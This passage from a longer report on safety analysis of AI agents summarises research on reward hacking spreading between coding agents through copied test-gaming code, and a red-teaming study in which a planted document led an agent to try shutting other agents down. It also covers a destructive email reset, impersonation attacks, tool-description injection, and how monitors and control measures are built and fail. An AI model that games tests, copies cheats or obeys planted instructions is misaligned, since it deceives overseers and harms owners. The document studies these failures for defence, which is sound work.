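Agents that see one another's work can also copy bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments on reward hacking, which is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Before each experiment began, Vaid preregistered it by fixing its design, sample size and main outcome in a written protocol.

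Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to change the tests or write code tailored to them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. It could also cheat by making the test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

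Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in the first 14 experiments, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Before submitting, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code from the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that told agents code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

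Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap may come from the problems themselves, because a problem that tempts one teammate probably tempts the others too. Vaid avoided this difficulty in a later experiment by writing the record in advance and varying only the number of accepted cheats:

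| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing one accepted cheat had a large effect on all three models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

An accepted cheat gives other agents a working method and a sign that cheating is permitted. Vaid separated the two by keeping the code the same and changing the record about it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. The sign of permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat when the record included the penalty.

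In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, however, and of the 172 agents that then saw it, 59 cheated. A worksheet for the reviewer alone would show a working safeguard, but whether it protects the team depends on what another part of the system does with the rejected code.

Cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The gap shrank to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore be a simple precaution, if the notes it receives don't include the cheat.

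The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents over five rounds. Each agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. Vaid planted 64 honest agents and one agent that cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on one problem rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Vaid did not assign neighbours' behaviour at random, so the experiments with prepared records are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

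None of the 3,055 submissions on the network experiment's other problem was a cheat, even though that problem also had a planted cheater. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread through a network, but how far it spreads may depend heavily on the task.

Vaid's total of 20,111 agents counts an agent again in each round, so the 2,292 agents in the networks account for 9,167 of the total. About 80% of the total ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the six frontier models tested, five came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, so the study can't show how agents from most other companies behave. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Language models confirmed which submissions counted as cheating, but were not shown which condition each came from.

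### How copying grows or dies out

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, by another group (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), suggests that no company's models are reliably immune. The researchers trained small open models in a setting where the models learned to tamper with the grading software. They then gave other models examples of the small models' code and set them new tasks. One trick was to add a file that makes failed tests appear as passes. Given ten examples of it, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

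This is nearly the reverse of Vaid's ranking, in which OpenAI's models copied and Anthropic's didn't. The two studies tested different models and cheats, so a low score in one is weak evidence about the other. GPT-5.5's score also changed with the setting. It used the trick in 24.9% of cases where its first attempt failed and it could try again after seeing the test results.

The trick could also pass between agents with different roles. When one of the small models wrote a plan instead of code, some of the agents that followed the plan tampered with the tests. Under one arrangement, Llama 3.3 did so on 40.9% of problems and Claude Opus 4.7 on 10.4%. Neither tampered with any tests when the planner was honest. In another test, the agents that assigned tasks did not cheat, but they often gave more work to the cheating agent because its record showed so many passes.

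Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will spread along a chain of agents. Each agent sees k submissions that passed the tests, picked at random from the previous agent's. Let x be the share of those submissions that are cheats. If x is small, the chance that an agent sees one is about kx. Let θ be the chance that it then submits a cheat, so it produces cheats at a rate of about kxθ. Let u be the chance that it solves the problem honestly when it sees no cheats. The next agent's share of cheats is then about kxθ/u, so each step multiplies the share by:

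R = kθ/u

Cheating grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five submissions and copies a lone cheat 10% of the time. On an easy task that it solves honestly 90% of the time, R is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, so cheating dies out. On a hard task that it solves honestly 30% of the time, R is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, so cheating grows. The agents are equally willing to copy in both cases, but the hard task produces fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

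Developers often start testing with tasks that their agents can already do, so a team of agents could look safe at first and then spread a cheat on harder tasks. In the experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated R rose above 1 on hard tasks when the code contained comments that justified the cheat. These comments became more common and more persuasive as the code passed along the chain. The formula doesn't account for this change because it treats θ as fixed.

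### Six agents and twenty researchers

The experiments so far took place in controlled settings. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead gave six agents email accounts, chat channels, file storage and memories, and left them running for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the program that deleted Yue's emails. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

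A researcher who did not own the agent Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added "holidays" on which Ash should behave in particular ways. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too. An analyst who checked only Ash's memory would have found a link that looked harmless.

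In another test, a researcher asked Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Each reply properly answered the previous message, and nobody had given either agent a rule for stopping. During an earlier exchange, Flux had treated its own messages as if a second copy of itself had written them, and posted its source code publicly to compare the two copies.

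Agreement between agents could also give false reassurance. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, and each cited the other's judgement as support. But they had checked the claim by asking the chat account that had supposedly been taken over. If the claim had been true, the impostor would have answered, and the agents would probably have reached the same conclusion.

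Responsibility was often unclear. A researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, and reset it when the researcher agreed. The owner lost the use of the agent's email, but the secret remained on the provider's server. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the researcher, the agent, the owner who set no access rules, the developers who allowed unrestricted commands, or the company that trained the model. They don't settle the question, which they say becomes harder when one agent's action triggers another's.

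The standard's HAZOP worksheet has a person's initials beside each action, but agents can divide a task without assigning every part of it, as the sub-agents with the invoices did. Afterwards, it can be hard to find where the failure began. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) treats this as a separate research problem, because a small mistake by one agent can affect many later steps before anything visibly goes wrong.

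*Agents of Chaos* doesn't show how often such failures happen. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and regarded a single example as enough to prove that one exists. The software was at an early stage, and people prompted most of the agents' actions. The study is useful because the failures occurred between agents with ordinary tools, in situations their developers could easily have overlooked.

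### When another agent catches the error

Extra agents can also make a system safer. In the same study, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the requests followed the same suspicious pattern, and Mira agreed to refuse similar ones. Neither conversation alone showed that the researcher was trying the same thing on both agents.

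Larger tests support the idea. Cemri and colleagues raised the success rate of one system by 15.6% by adding a step that checked the work against the overall goal. Hu and colleagues found that separate reviewers blocked most of the cheating programs, but most reviewers did worse when they could see that a program had passed the tests. A pass is misleading when a program cheats, because the cheat was designed to produce it.

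An independent solution also helps keep cheats out. Hu and colleagues had an agent combine four candidate programs, one of them from a cheating agent, into a final version. If at least one honest agent's program also passed, almost none of the final versions contained the cheat. Cheats remained more often when no honest program passed, so the method was weakest on the hardest tasks.

The timing of a warning can decide whether it works. Vaid had an honest agent name the faulty test and repeat the rule in the team's chat. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already labelled it as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled code, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat without a warning, 12 with a warning from one agent and 2 with warnings from two. Where the warning appeared also mattered, since a note in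 the record above the honest agent's code made almost no difference.

Vaid therefore suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and making sure warnings arrive before then. Hidden tests would help because they supply information that the worker and the reviewer don't already share. Removing rejected cheats from the record is another obvious step, but the experiments didn't test it.

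Reviewers also reject good work. In Hu and colleagues' tests, even reviewers that let through almost no cheats rejected some genuine solutions. When most work is correct, mistaken rejections can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a worker completes 1,000 tasks and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer that catches 95% of the errors but rejects 10% of the correct work will stop about 48 errors and 95 correct results, so about two-thirds of its rejections will be mistaken.

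Cemri and colleagues also found that teams of agents often did little better than a single agent on common tests, so a developer shouldn't assume that a larger team is worth its extra risks. If the invoice agent does use a second sub-agent to check the first, giving it the original invoices and the manager's exact words will make the check more useful. With only the first sub-agent's list, the second sub-agent can't discover that an amount is wrong or that one supplier's payment should wait.

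## Methods that examine the whole system

Adding a second sub-agent that can see the original invoices closes a gap the developers already know about. To find gaps they haven't noticed, they have to examine the agent as a whole by adding global nodes, reviewing the interfaces between parts, applying STPA, testing the complete agent in simulation, or monitoring it once it is in use. Testing often includes red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make the agent fail. Each method starts from a different description of the agent, so analysts mostly miss what that description leaves out.

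| Method | What the analyst supplies | What it produces | What it reaches best | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global nodes | A list of what several parts share | Extra HAZOP rows | Shared causes | Causes that nobody listed as shared |
| Interface review | A list of connections and what may cross each one | Rules for each connection | Disturbances that travel one step | Chains in which each step looks acceptable |
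| STPA | Losses, hazards and a control diagram | Unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and constraints | Conflicts between working parts | Controllers or feedback missing from the diagram |
| Simulation and red-teaming | A working copy of the agent, scenarios and a test for harm | Failures that actually happened in the copy | Long chains, and combinations that the scenarios include | Scenarios nobody wrote and harms nobody measures |
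| Monitoring | Logs and a rule for what counts as abnormal | Alerts and incident records | All three mechanisms, once they occur | Harm that comes before the alert |

### Global nodes and interface reviews

In a plant, a global node represents a shared item such as electric power. In an agent, the shared items are the model its parts run on, the standing instructions, the shared memory, the permissions and the person who approves its actions. With these five items and seven guidewords, the invoice agent needs at most 35 extra rows. For example, LESS applied to the approver's attention covers a manager who approves 60 payments without reading them, which weakens every safeguard that relies on the manager's check. OTHER THAN applied to the model covers the provider replacing it with a new version.

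In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical coding agent inside an AI company. They point out that a new model would change the agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitors stayed tuned to the old one. The company's policies also shape the developers' work, the agent, the code review and the monitoring all at once. Over several months, managers might grant exceptions, switch off alerts that never catch anything and leave the review rules unchanged as the workload grows. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they weaken every safeguard.

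An interface review covers the connections between parts. For each connection, the analyst writes down what the sender means, what the receiver assumes and what may pass between them. In the invoice example, the second sub-agent called a list "checked" because it added up, and the third took this to mean that the amounts matched the invoices. An analyst who wrote those two meanings side by side would see the problem. An agent with ten parts has at most 90 one-way connections (10 × 9), so reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take up to 15 hours.

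Software can do some of this work. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes a program that reads the code of MCP servers, which supply agents with tools, and traces data from the agent's request into the tool and from the tool's result back to the agent. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) used a language model to review 12,230 tools and flagged 5,666 as potentially risky. In a check of the model's accuracy, 85.5% of its warnings were correct and it caught 98.0% of the risky tools. If those rates hold for all the tools, about 820 of the warnings were false and the model missed about 100 risky tools.

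A clean result can also mean that the reviewing program couldn't read the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers. A program that only read the code caught both Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript, a language it handled badly. Running the servers in a closed environment exposed all seven.

Interface reviews are weaker on longer chains. The false bank details travelled from an email to a note, then to a list, and then to a payment. A reviewer could reasonably allow supplier details to cross each of those connections. The reviewer would find the problem only by also asking, at the last connection, where the details first came from.

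### STPA applied to AI systems

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analyses an AI company that uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether the agent can be trusted. The agent can read and write code and browse the web, while other models and human auditors check its work. Mylius lists six losses and 18 hazards, then examines in detail the hazard of the agent sending sensitive data outside the company.

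Mylius could compare the STPA with a safety case that other researchers had already sketched for the same arrangement. The STPA added causes the sketch had not made explicit. For example, the security team might detect a problem but delay the shutdown because of commercial pressure. A command to clear the agent's memory might fail without anyone checking, or the agent might persuade a human auditor that its work was safe. These causes involve the organisation as much as the software, so tests of the model alone would not reveal them.

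The comparison is weak evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The paper does not report how many hours its own analysis took, but it cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Fixing those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

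Carlucci and colleagues set HAZOP aside because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear intent and doesn't suit adversaries. They modelled their coding agent with three controllers and eight hazards. In their main example, the safety team orders a shutdown after the agent has done harm. A HAZOP team could find the same deviation by applying LATE to "stop", as in the case of the deleted emails, so the example doesn't justify leaving HAZOP out. STPA helps more with finding why the order came late. For example, the team might have seen the danger but had to wait for a decision, or the warning might have sat in a queue.

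Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for ordinary variations in several activities that could combine into something dangerous. FRAM suits conflicts and gradual change because it doesn't require any part to fail. Besides the drifting policies and the new model, they describe two other patterns. In one, the agent writes more of the company's code and tests, and its own habits become the standard for judging its later work. In the other, reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code may confirm the explanation instead of examining the code independently. All four patterns come from public documents, and the researchers have not confirmed that any of them occurs in a real company.

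They applied a third method to published safety policies and recorded about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the policies name someone who can widen an agent's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. An analyst working from a list of existing parts would easily overlook a missing control.

For some hazards, the control diagram has to include the model's development. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 studies of systems that use machine learning and found only two that modelled development as well as operation. The paper's own version of STPA, DeepSTPA, adds the stages of training and the layers inside the model. On an automatic emergency brake, it traced a wrong braking signal to a developer who left a secondary goal out of the training reward. Analysts who studied only the finished car would see the wrong signal but not that cause. The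 thumbs-up reward in the ChatGPT update is also part of training.

Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA "comprehensive" at finding hazards and ordinary STPA "partial", but they rate DeepSTPA's time and cost "high" and ordinary STPA's "low". They give no counts, and the ordinary analysis came from another group's paper, so it is hard to tell from the ratings how many more hazards the extra work finds.

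#### A calendar agent with three tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the most practical application to a language-model agent. It studies a much smaller system, an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change events and send email. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

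The leak comes from a conflict between two reasonable aims, keeping people informed and keeping the user's affairs private. It happens with no attacker involved and every tool working as intended. Doshi and colleagues identified what each person affected by the agent values, used those values to define the losses to prevent, and derived two requirements. Emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone attending an event about any change to it.

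They then made the requirements precise enough for software to enforce. Every event detail is private to the people attending that event, anything derived from it is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Each change must also lead directly to one email per attendee. They used a program called Alloy to check every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule events and notify people.

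This is a much stronger result than a low failure rate in tests, but it applies to the formal model, not to a running product. It also depends on correct labels, because the rule lets the treatment appointment through if the software marks it as public.

#### The same workflow, examined twice

Few studies apply both a node-by-node method and STPA to the same system. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) is one, and covers a robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. The researchers first applied SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer systems, with five guidewords for each step. They then used STPA to examine what the radiographer and the patient might do.

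SHARD was good at finding wrong settings, missed faults and actions that came too early. STPA added seven patterns of error that could occur at any step, such as misreading the robot's status or trusting it too much. Together, the two analyses led to a few requirements that did not fit any single function, including a pause for the patient's posture to settle after every change. The study supports using both methods, but it can't show which one finds more because the team limited STPA to human actions to avoid repeating the SHARD results.

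### An agent that approves payments

Suppose an agent approves payments to suppliers, a payment tool sends the money, and a manager sets the limits. The company wants to avoid two hazards: paying money it doesn't owe, and failing to pay money it does owe. The analyst takes the control action "approve payment" and applies STPA's four possibilities:

| Possibility | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
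|---|---|---|
| No action | The agent does not approve a valid invoice before it is due | The company fails to pay what it owes |
| Action when it is unsafe | The agent approves an invoice that is in dispute | The company pays what it doesn't owe |
| Wrong time | The agent approves a payment before anyone has verified the account | The company pays what it doesn't owe |
| Wrong duration | The approval stays valid after the tool has sent the money | The company pays what it doesn't owe |

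In the last row, the agent approves £1,050, and the tool sends it. The bank is slow to confirm, so after 30 seconds the tool correctly reports that it has received no confirmation. The agent's instructions are to retry failed payments, and it mistakes "not confirmed" for "failed". It calls the tool again with the same approval, which is still valid, and the supplier receives £2,100.

The tool, the bank and the agent all followed their instructions. A more reliable tool would not help much, because the agent draws the wrong conclusion from an accurate message. The analyst therefore writes a constraint that each approval permits only one payment, of one amount, to one account.

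Suppose the developers enforce this by cancelling the approval as soon as the tool tries to use it. If the payment then fails, the invoice goes unpaid, which is the other hazard. A better design suspends the approval while the result is unknown, checks with the bank, and restores the approval only if the bank confirms that no money moved.

A HAZOP team could also have found the double payment by applying the guide word MORE to "payment". The team would then need to know how the agent handles a missing confirmation, which is in the agent's instructions, not the tool's. An STPA analyst routinely checks the agent's instructions because the last step of STPA is to ask what the controller believed and why.

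Developers can enforce such a constraint outside the model. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes software that sits between the model's decision and the action, and blocks steps that come out of order or more often than the workflow allows. It stops an approval from being used twice, but it doesn't catch a secret hidden in the content of a permitted call. Because it doesn't check content, it would also allow a single, properly approved payment to a fraudulent account, so the constraint on accounts needs a separate check.

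### Simulation and monitoring

Simulation has an advantage over every kind of worksheet because it runs the agent. If the agent makes a double payment in a test account, analysts can observe the failure, whereas they still have to judge whether an STPA scenario could happen. The agent may also do things that no analyst thought of, but the test will only catch them if a scenario leads the agent there and something detects the harm.

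Automation now makes large test sets easy to produce. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) contains 1,072 scenarios for agents, including 960 generated by software. Two people reviewed 160 of the generated scenarios and agreed in 147 cases on whether the scenario was acceptable. The scenarios fall into 16 categories of risk, so a hazard outside those categories will appear only by chance.

An agent that completes n independent test runs without harm could still have a true harm rate as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). For 1,072 clean runs, that limit is 0.28%, so an agent that does 10,000 tasks a month could cause harm in up to about 28 of them. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is hard to show for interactions that nobody has predicted.

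Monitoring doesn't require anyone to predict the cause of a problem, as long as someone can recognise the result. The operators at Milford Haven needed a mass balance, and a similar check is possible for money, though not for information. Every night, software can compare the total paid to each supplier with the total of that supplier's valid invoices. A mismatch would reveal a double payment, a misread amount or a disputed invoice, whichever part of the system caused it. The comparison would miss a correct amount paid into a fraudster's account, which might be discovered only when the supplier complained.

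The speed of monitoring also matters. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both say they monitor their internal agents after a session ends, and they discuss a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that made one payment a minute would make 30 in that time. Slow monitoring is therefore better suited to reversible actions.

To catch gradual change, Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much activity the monitors cover, how long people take to act on an alert, how much code agents write compared with how much reviewers can handle, and how many exceptions to the rules there are and how long they last. A company could track these figures without knowing which accident the changes might lead to.

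### How many hazards does each method find?

No study seems to have applied all five methods to one AI agent and counted the results. Most available measurements are of language models acting as the analyst, and these measurements depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

The number of unsafe control actions that STPA identifies varies widely with the language model used. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, ran the same STPA program with five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The longer lists may be more thorough, or they may split the same hazards into more entries.

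Results on quality are mixed. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), reviewers judged all 22 of a model's loss scenarios correct and useful, and the software found links between items that had been missed in the STPA handbook. The model started from a control diagram and worked examples. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA and FRAM on their own, and neither used systems thinking or followed up on its earlier answers. In the HAZOP experiment where most of the models' scenarios were invalid, the safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures, which rely on people to follow them.

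Newer models still have trouble with context. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from the car industry and set 1,000 aside to test nine models, including GPT-5.5. Every case involved the same fault, unintended drive force, and only the traffic situation changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored close to 1 for naming who might be hurt, but the best score for tracing how the fault would lead to an accident in that particular situation was 0.2. With prompts for step-by-step reasoning, the share of hazardous cases that the models rated as needing no special safety measures rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Finding cross-node hazards also depends on following a fault through its surroundings, which was the hardest task for the models.

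Models also tend to produce hazards that people already know about. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) generated 8,356 risk scenarios for AI agents at work. A group of 45 workers rated a sample 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility but 2.96 for originality. Such scenarios are useful for filling in a checklist but less useful for finding an interaction that nobody has seen.

How people use the model's list may matter as much as its quality. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI draft spend most of their time checking it (60% to 70%, by Siddique's own estimate) and look less for what it omits. As an invented example, suppose a team would find 70% of the hazards alone and a model would find 50%. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, together they find 85%. If the team reads the model's draft first and then finds only 40%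 of what the model missed, the total is 70%, the same as the team would find alone. The order of work is easy to change, so separate analyses are worth trying.

### Whole-system methods can miss hazards too

These methods arguably share the weakness they are supposed to correct in HAZOP. STPA depends on its control diagram and simulation on its scenarios, just as HAZOP depends on its nodes. An analyst who left out the program that displayed Copilot's answers would miss the leak with either STPA or simulation.

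Users of these methods largely agree that the results depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to draw different diagrams from the same documents, and they call their results candidates, not a complete list. Siddique says five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees. The effort required can also limit who takes part. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of algorithms in public services, the researchers found full STPA too complex for their participants and asked them only to help map the system.

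General-purpose agents are even harder to analyze. *ARGOS* (2026), which is about robots, points out that automated hazard analysis usually starts from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", but a user can ask for something that isn't on any list. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with one job, because nobody can write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything.

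The objection refutes the claim that STPA or simulation finds every hazard, but adding them can still help because methods that start from different descriptions can miss different things. A test that runs the real display program can expose a leak through it even if nobody drew it on a diagram. Running the JavaScript servers also exposed faults that reading their code did not.

The benefit shrinks if all the descriptions come from one source. If the company's list of tools omits one, the HAZOP has no node for that tool, the control diagram has no arrow for it and the test environment has no copy of it. The incomplete list is then a common cause of failure for all three methods. The best check is to compare the list with the deployed agent's logs, which record the tools the agent called.

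### When the agent changes after the analysis

An analysis describes the agent as it was when the analysis was done. Adding one tool to an agent that has 20 creates 20 new pairs of tools and 1,261 new chains of three calls (21³ − 20³). It may also make the old worksheets wrong, as when the office assistant gained a message tool and what had been a nuisance became a leak.

The addition may happen without anyone deciding to make it. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) explains that an agent's software typically asks each connected server which tools it offers and puts their descriptions into the text the model uses to make decisions. A server's operator can therefore add a tool or reword a description after the company has finished its analysis. A misleading description can influence the agent before it calls the tool.

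Software can at least detect the change. Tetteh and colleagues' program stores a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the system description. This check misses changes to the system that nobody has added to the description, so developers should also hash the live list of tools, their descriptions, the permissions, the standing instructions and the model version. If a hash doesn't match the one in the analysis, the agent can refuse the new tool or continue with fewer permissions until someone has reviewed the change.

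The review doesn't have to start from nothing:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to examine again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Severity ratings that assumed the agent could not do something | Its capabilities, its connections, and every row whose consequence depends on them |
| New sub-agent | Who knows the user's restrictions and who checks the work | The control diagram and the delegation messages |
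| New model version | Test results, monitor settings and the independence of a reviewer | The simulations, and the errors that the worker and reviewer share |
| New permission or exception | Safeguards that relied on the old limit | Every row that lists that limit as a safeguard |

Doshi and colleagues suggest labeling every tool with what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. A rule such as "no private data to tools that write outside the company" would then cover a new tool as soon as it was added. The labels are only as reliable as their source, though, and Doshi and colleagues say that tools from an open market would need certification or some other reason to trust them.

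Re-analysis takes less work when the records are good. Mylius recommends linking each safeguard to the scenario it prevents, and that scenario to an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss. When something changes, the company can follow the links to find the parts of the safety case it has to revise.

### What a safety case may claim

If a safety case contains the sentence "The team examined every listed deviation in every node," an auditor can check it by counting the entries. There should be 1,200 for the invented plant with 60 nodes.

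Even here, a full table can mislead. Tetteh and colleagues' program creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, so the model can't skip one unnoticed. It also rejects any report described in its own text as "complete". But one model's answers broke off in eight slots, and the program marked those slots "not applicable". It kept a record of this, which is good practice, yet an auditor who only counted entries would have found none missing.

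Companies may be tempted to go from the checkable sentence to a much larger one, "The team identified all hazards." The argument needs three more premises:

1. The team examined every listed deviation in every node.
2. The list includes every deviation that matters.
3. Whenever a deviation was dangerous, the team recognised the danger.
4. Every hazard appears as a deviation within one node, or another analysis has found it.
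5. Therefore, the team identified all hazards.

The third premise can fail when a whole team shares a false belief, such as Shell's about ethylbenzene. The fourth is the only premise that node-by-node worksheets omit entirely. Its first half is false for the agents described here, whose leaks, lost restrictions and double payments involve several parts. Its second half concerns hazards that nobody has found yet, and Siddique argues that no one can verify such a claim before deployment.

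A safety case built from STPA has the same limit, because it can't reveal a scenario that the analysis left out. Mylius shows how to break the main claim into losses, hazards, unsafe actions and scenarios, with evidence of a safeguard for each scenario. An auditor can then trace the argument and easily see any listed scenario that has no safeguard.

Evidence can still make the fourth premise more credible. The company can show that its inventory matches the logs, that someone reviewed every connection, and that tests of the complete agent found few hazards that the analysts had missed. It can also estimate how many hazards remain, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. If one team finds n₁ hazards, a separate team finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the total is roughly:

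N = n₁n₂/m

Suppose the teams find 40 and 30 hazards, with 24 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30/24, or 50. Together they have found 46, so about four remain unfound. But the formula assumes that the teams' misses are unrelated. If another 20 hazards can be found only with knowledge that neither team has, the true total is 70 and the estimate is still 50. Two analyses by the same language model would be especially likely to produce such an underestimate.

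The company can therefore defend a narrower claim, that its teams examined every listed deviation, every listed connection and four possibilities for every control action in the attached diagram. The claim would cover a named version of the agent with a stated model, tools and permissions. The company could add the number of tests, the estimate of undiscovered hazards with its assumptions, and the safeguard for each serious hazard found. It should also state which harms the monitors would detect and how quickly someone could stop the agent. If the agent changes, or monitoring reveals an interaction that the analysis left out, the claim should lapse until someone reviews it again.
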